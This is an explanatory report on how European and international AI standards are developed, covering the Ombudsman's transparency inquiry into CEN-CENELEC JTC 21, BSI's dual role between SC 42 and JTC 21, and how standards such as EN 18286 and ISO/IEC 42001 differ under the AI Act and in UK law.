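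The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that these standards involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produced them. The Court of Justice had held that the Commission must monitor that work in detail.

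In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the results, but said it could not interfere in technical content. It opposed opening up the working documents, arguing that the court ruling on public access does not cover draft standards, because they have no legal effect before citation, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards drafting, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

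The Commission had already told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not hold the minutes or any documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials from its AI Office had access to JTC 21's folders on the closed platform. They could not have looked up the experts' employers there, but they could apparently have opened the minutes. Few critics are likely to be reassured by the distinction between holding a document and having access to it.

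The Commission's accounts of who takes part are also hard to reconcile. In January 2025 it acknowledged that most participants came from industry. A year later it cited a JTC 21 survey, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the survey may have classified people differently, since an independent expert can also be a consultant with industry clients. The public cannot check because the results are on the closed platform.

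Groups outside industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads Working Group 2, which is responsible for EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly just monitors the work. All four receive EU funding for their standards work.

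In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC defended their confidentiality rules and pointed to the public Enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. An issue of that newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), described all ongoing projects as confidential and referred readers to their national standards bodies for details.

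The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she was not fully satisfied, and in May 2026 she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies.

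The European Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open about the development of EU standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission does not have to comply, because the Ombudsman's decisions are not binding.

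## How BSI combines European and international AI standards

ART/1 works on both international AI standards in SC 42 and European ones in JTC 21, and the two programmes overlap. For example, SC 42 is writing guidance on human oversight while JTC 21 is drafting a European Standard on it. SC 42 has the larger output, with 44 documents published and 48 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. When both committees cover a subject, BSI's membership of CEN and CENELEC limits which text it may publish in Britain.

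### From an international text to a European one

CEN-CENELEC's rules require the European bodies to check first whether a published international standard would be acceptable in Europe, or whether ISO or IEC could develop one under its agreement with them. CEN's agreement with ISO is the Vienna Agreement of 1991, revised in 2001. CENELEC's agreement with IEC also dates from 1991 and has been called the Frankfurt Agreement since 2016. Under both, the European side can offer a project to the international body, and members on each side then approve the same text in parallel. BSI votes at both the European and international levels.

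A European committee can also adopt a finished international standard, as JTC 21 has mostly done with SC 42's work. In 2023 it adopted the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine-learning systems. BSI has also withdrawn British editions of other SC 42 standards. It lists them without giving reasons, but the dates are consistent with the arrival of European editions.

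| SC 42 document | Subject | BSI withdrew its earlier edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias | February 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | February 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | June 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 8183 | Data life cycle | June 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | August 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 5259, parts 1, 3 and 4 | Data quality | June 2025 |
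| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | March 2026 |

According to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the new edition has no technical differences from the withdrawn 2023 edition, and customers who bought both by mistake can ask for a refund.

ISO and IEC keep control of a text after Europe adopts it. CEN and CENELEC normally review their standards at least every five years, but they leave the review of adopted international standards to ISO and IEC. A British expert who wants to change the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has to work through SC 42.

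### What standstill prevents

Standstill is a member's duty not to publish national standards that would undermine a European Standard in force or in preparation. It applies to individual projects, so JTC 21's existence does not by itself prevent BSI from writing British standards on AI. The duty usually begins when CEN or CENELEC adopts a project. For work the Commission has requested, it begins no later than the Technical Board's agreement in principle.

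BSI may still publish an ISO or IEC standard unchanged if no European Standard exists on the subject, provided it notifies the Technical Board first. If SC 42 finishes its human oversight guidance before JTC 21 finishes prEN 18229-3, BSI can publish the international text while the European one is still in draft. If JTC 21 finishes first, BSI would have to show that the guidance was completely in line with the European Standard or ask the Technical Board for an exemption, and the board has up to five months to decide.

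Once CEN or CENELEC publishes a European Standard, members bound by it normally have six months to publish the identical text and withdraw any conflicting national standards. They cannot drop a clause or choose among options that the standard leaves to its users. BSI therefore could not sell a less demanding British standard for the same purpose as EN 18286.

### The UK in SC 42

BSI's vote counts for more in SC 42 than in JTC 21. In SC 42, each participating country has one vote, so on paper the UK has the same voting power as the United States or China, and no separate count excludes it. A draft international standard generally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

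BSI has long preferred to work at the international level. Around the time JTC 21 began, it described its AI standards work as "primarily internationally focused". Bell (2021), writing as BSI's director of standards policy, explained this general approach in *Trade with the EU and beyond*. He said that British manufacturers, regulators and consumers had consistently asked BSI to put international work first because it let them shape the terms of global trade. He also said that the UK had more experts on ISO committees than any other country. That comparison covers all of ISO's subjects and shows little about SC 42, though SC 42 did produce ISO/IEC 42006, the certification standard on which BSI's managers claimed British leadership.

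British experts can influence European standards indirectly through SC 42, since JTC 21 may adopt what they help to write. But their influence is more limited for the AI Act, because the Commission told CEN and CENELEC not to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts unless those texts were compatible with the Act.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 look like substitutes for each other because both describe a management system for an organisation that works with AI, and both require documented policies, assigned responsibilities and continuing checks. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 under Working Group 2 of JTC 21, the group that also drafted EN 18286.

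ISO/IEC 42001 differs in its purpose, which is to help an organisation develop or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", according to the scope published by EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, including a bank that only buys AI tools. The organisation sets its own AI policy and objectives, then compares its measures with the 38 controls listed in an annex. It may leave out controls if it records a justification.

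The European Commission said it requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not align with the quality management system that the AI Act requires. JTC 21's draft of that standard, EN 18286, defined quality as compliance with the Act, so a provider that follows it cannot set a less demanding objective for itself.

A company that sells recruitment software and already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could probably reuse much of its record-keeping, staff training and internal auditing. It would still have to show that its management system covers all thirteen elements of Article 17, such as reporting serious incidents. An auditor could have found that system sound under ISO/IEC 42001 without checking it against that list.

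European adoption did not close this gap. EN ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both European Standards, but EVS lists no EU directive or regulation for EN ISO/IEC 42001. CEN's catalogue entry for EN 18286 links it to the AI Act and to both versions of the Commission's request.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and prEN 18228

The two risk standards differ more sharply because they use different definitions of "risk". ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, the general international guide to risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In prEN 18228, that harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

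The definition changes which responses are acceptable. ISO 31000 lets an organisation share a risk through insurance or a contract, or take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejected older applicants, the provider could insure itself against lawsuits and considerably reduce its own financial risk, but the applicants would be no better off. Under prEN 18228, the provider has to reduce the risk to the applicants.

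ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consider the effects of AI on individuals and society, but it is guidance and contains no requirements that an assessor could check. The draft European Standard contains such requirements, although it lets each provider choose its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre made the same distinction in their 2024 analysis of standards for the Act. They argued that harmonised standards must address risks to individuals and focus on the AI system as a product, whereas existing international work concentrated on organisations and their objectives.

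The European text may still change. DIN's public consultation on prEN 18228 ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

### The case for international texts and the case for European ones

The main argument for staying close to ISO and IEC standards is trade. A company that sells in Britain, Germany and Japan would rather build one management system than three. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also requires governments, in most cases, to base technical regulations on international standards. Bell relied on both points in 2021, although he was talking about products in general. He said that using the same standards in the UK and the EU spared manufacturers separate production lines and expensive modifications.

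JTC 21 began with much the same preference. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) called for the committee to avoid duplicating international work and to write its own standards on subjects that other bodies were not covering. It estimated that a European Standard takes three to five years to develop, and the committee then expected to need the AI Act standards by the end of 2024. Adopting finished international texts was one way to save time. The plan also suggested workshop agreements, which a group of named participants can settle among themselves in 12 to 18 months. The Commission's insistence on texts that fit the Act probably added to the delay.

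The Commission also says it prefers international standards, but only where they match the law. This is the stronger position for harmonised standards, because if the Commission attached the presumption of conformity to ISO/IEC 23894, a provider could gain it by managing risks to its own business. The trade agreement also allows this position, since governments may depart from international standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health.

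The JTC 21 plan also said that, apart from legal fit, "EU leadership ambition" could justify a very active European programme in some cases. A non-European company could fairly see that as industrial policy. The EU is also trying to influence the international texts. Its StandICT programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts for work in international standards bodies. If these experts bring SC 42's texts closer to EU law, JTC 21 will have less reason to write its own.

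BSI can promote international standards in SC 42 and still help to write European ones, which its members need for the EU market. Having two sets of standards mainly burdens companies that sell both inside and outside Europe, since they may end up maintaining a system that satisfies ISO/IEC 42001 for some customers and EN 18286 for regulators.

### The copyright dispute

ISO and IEC have their own reason to be wary of harmonised standards because of the dispute over free access to them. In the Public.Resource.Org case, C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose four standards, three on toys and one on nickel, but did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards. ISO and IEC later sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over access to harmonised standards that contain their texts.

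ISO and IEC sell the same text worldwide. If anyone can get it free from the Commission because it is also a harmonised standard, ISO and IEC could lose sales in countries where EU law doesn't apply. They might then become reluctant to let CEN and CENELEC use their work in harmonised standards. With a standard developed in Europe, such as EN 18286, the European bodies and the national members that sell it, including BSI, would lose sales instead.

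JTC 21 wrote its own standards because the Commission had objected to the substance of the international texts, not because of this issue. But the issue could affect later choices. For example, the draft logging standard refers readers to ISO/IEC 24970. Free access to the European text would be of limited use to a small company that still had to buy the international standard to follow it.

### What the European standards mean in the UK

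BSI published EN 18286 as BS EN 18286 on 23 July 2026. Its announcement, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" with the Act, which was premature because the Commission had not yet cited the standard.

The British edition has no legal effect under the AI Act in Great Britain, because the Act is not law there. A Manchester company that sells a recruitment tool only to British employers can follow EN 18286 as good practice, or a customer can require it by contract, but no British regulator has to presume anything from the company's compliance with it.

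The UK's designated standards give a similar presumption under British product law. According to Bell, about 3,500 European standards had this status in 2021, when the British and EU lists were still the same. Great Britain has no general counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so there is no obvious legal duty for which the government could designate EN 18286.

If Parliament created such a duty, the government could choose EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 or something else. It could not rely on BSI to write a British Standard that conflicted with EN 18286, because BSI has promised CEN and CENELEC not to publish one. The government could put different requirements directly into law, but that might hurt BSI in its membership assessments.

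Under its post-Brexit arrangements, Northern Ireland still follows much of the EU's product law, including the harmonised standards that support it. The AI Act came later, and a new EU law of this kind applies there only if the UK and the EU agree to add it. Without that agreement, EN 18286 would have no legal force in Northern Ireland as a route to compliance. Makers of machinery or medical devices that contain AI face the most uncertainty, because EU rules already apply there to the product itself.

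BS EN 18286 has the same text as the German and French editions. A British firm that sells high-risk AI in the EU can therefore buy the standard from BSI, build one quality management system, and rely on the presumption of conformity in all 27 EU countries.

### BSI's interest in certification

BSI earns money from AI standards after publishing them. It already certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and tests AI products. In October 2026, it launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

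EN 18286 creates another possible market for BSI. In a webinar on 21 July, BSI (2026) presented certification to the standard as "one potential avenue for presumed conformity". The wording is cautious, but a customer could easily misread it. The Act does not require a certificate. The presumption comes from following a standard that the Commission has cited, so a provider that follows EN 18286 and keeps good evidence has the same legal benefit as one that pays BSI to confirm it. Certification may still be worth paying for to reassure customers or to find mistakes before a regulator does.

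BSI also wants to carry out the assessments that the Act does require. In March 2026 BSI announced that it had gained accreditation to assess three kinds of high-risk system: remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Accreditation confirms that an assessor is competent. To become a notified body, the assessor must also be a legal entity established in the EU and be designated by an authority in a member state.

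BSI's British companies cannot meet that last condition, but its Dutch company, BSI Group The Netherlands, can, and it is already a notified body for medical devices. It is unclear whether the Dutch company holds the AI accreditation and whether an authority has designated it under the AI Act. Until a designation is confirmed, providers should not treat the accreditation as permission to issue certificates under the Act.

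BSI's commercial incentives are mixed. More standards give BSI more to sell and certify. But a provider of biometric systems can avoid assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full, so finishing JTC 21's programme would reduce demand for compulsory assessments. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, a BSI company designated as a notified body would gain customers. There is no sign that BSI's experts have slowed the work for this reason, and BSI could not easily delay it alone.

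BSI Standards Limited publishes the standards, while other companies in the BSI group certify and assess. Accreditation rules also require certifiers to manage threats to their impartiality and forbid them from consulting on the management systems they certify.

These safeguards do not keep certifiers out of standards committees, and the AI Act calls for notified bodies to take part in European standards work or at least keep up with it. SecurityBrief UK listed certification bodies, along with AI providers, regulators and academics, among those involved in EN 18286. Certifiers' experience is useful because they know which requirements an auditor can check. But they also have a financial interest in requirements that companies will pay them to check, and JTC 21's confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to judge how much that interest affects the text.

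BSI's commercial side shares its name with the national standards body, which adds to the confusion. When the commercial side tested a facial recognition company's product, Biometric Update ran the headline *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, which presented the result as carrying the standards body's authority.
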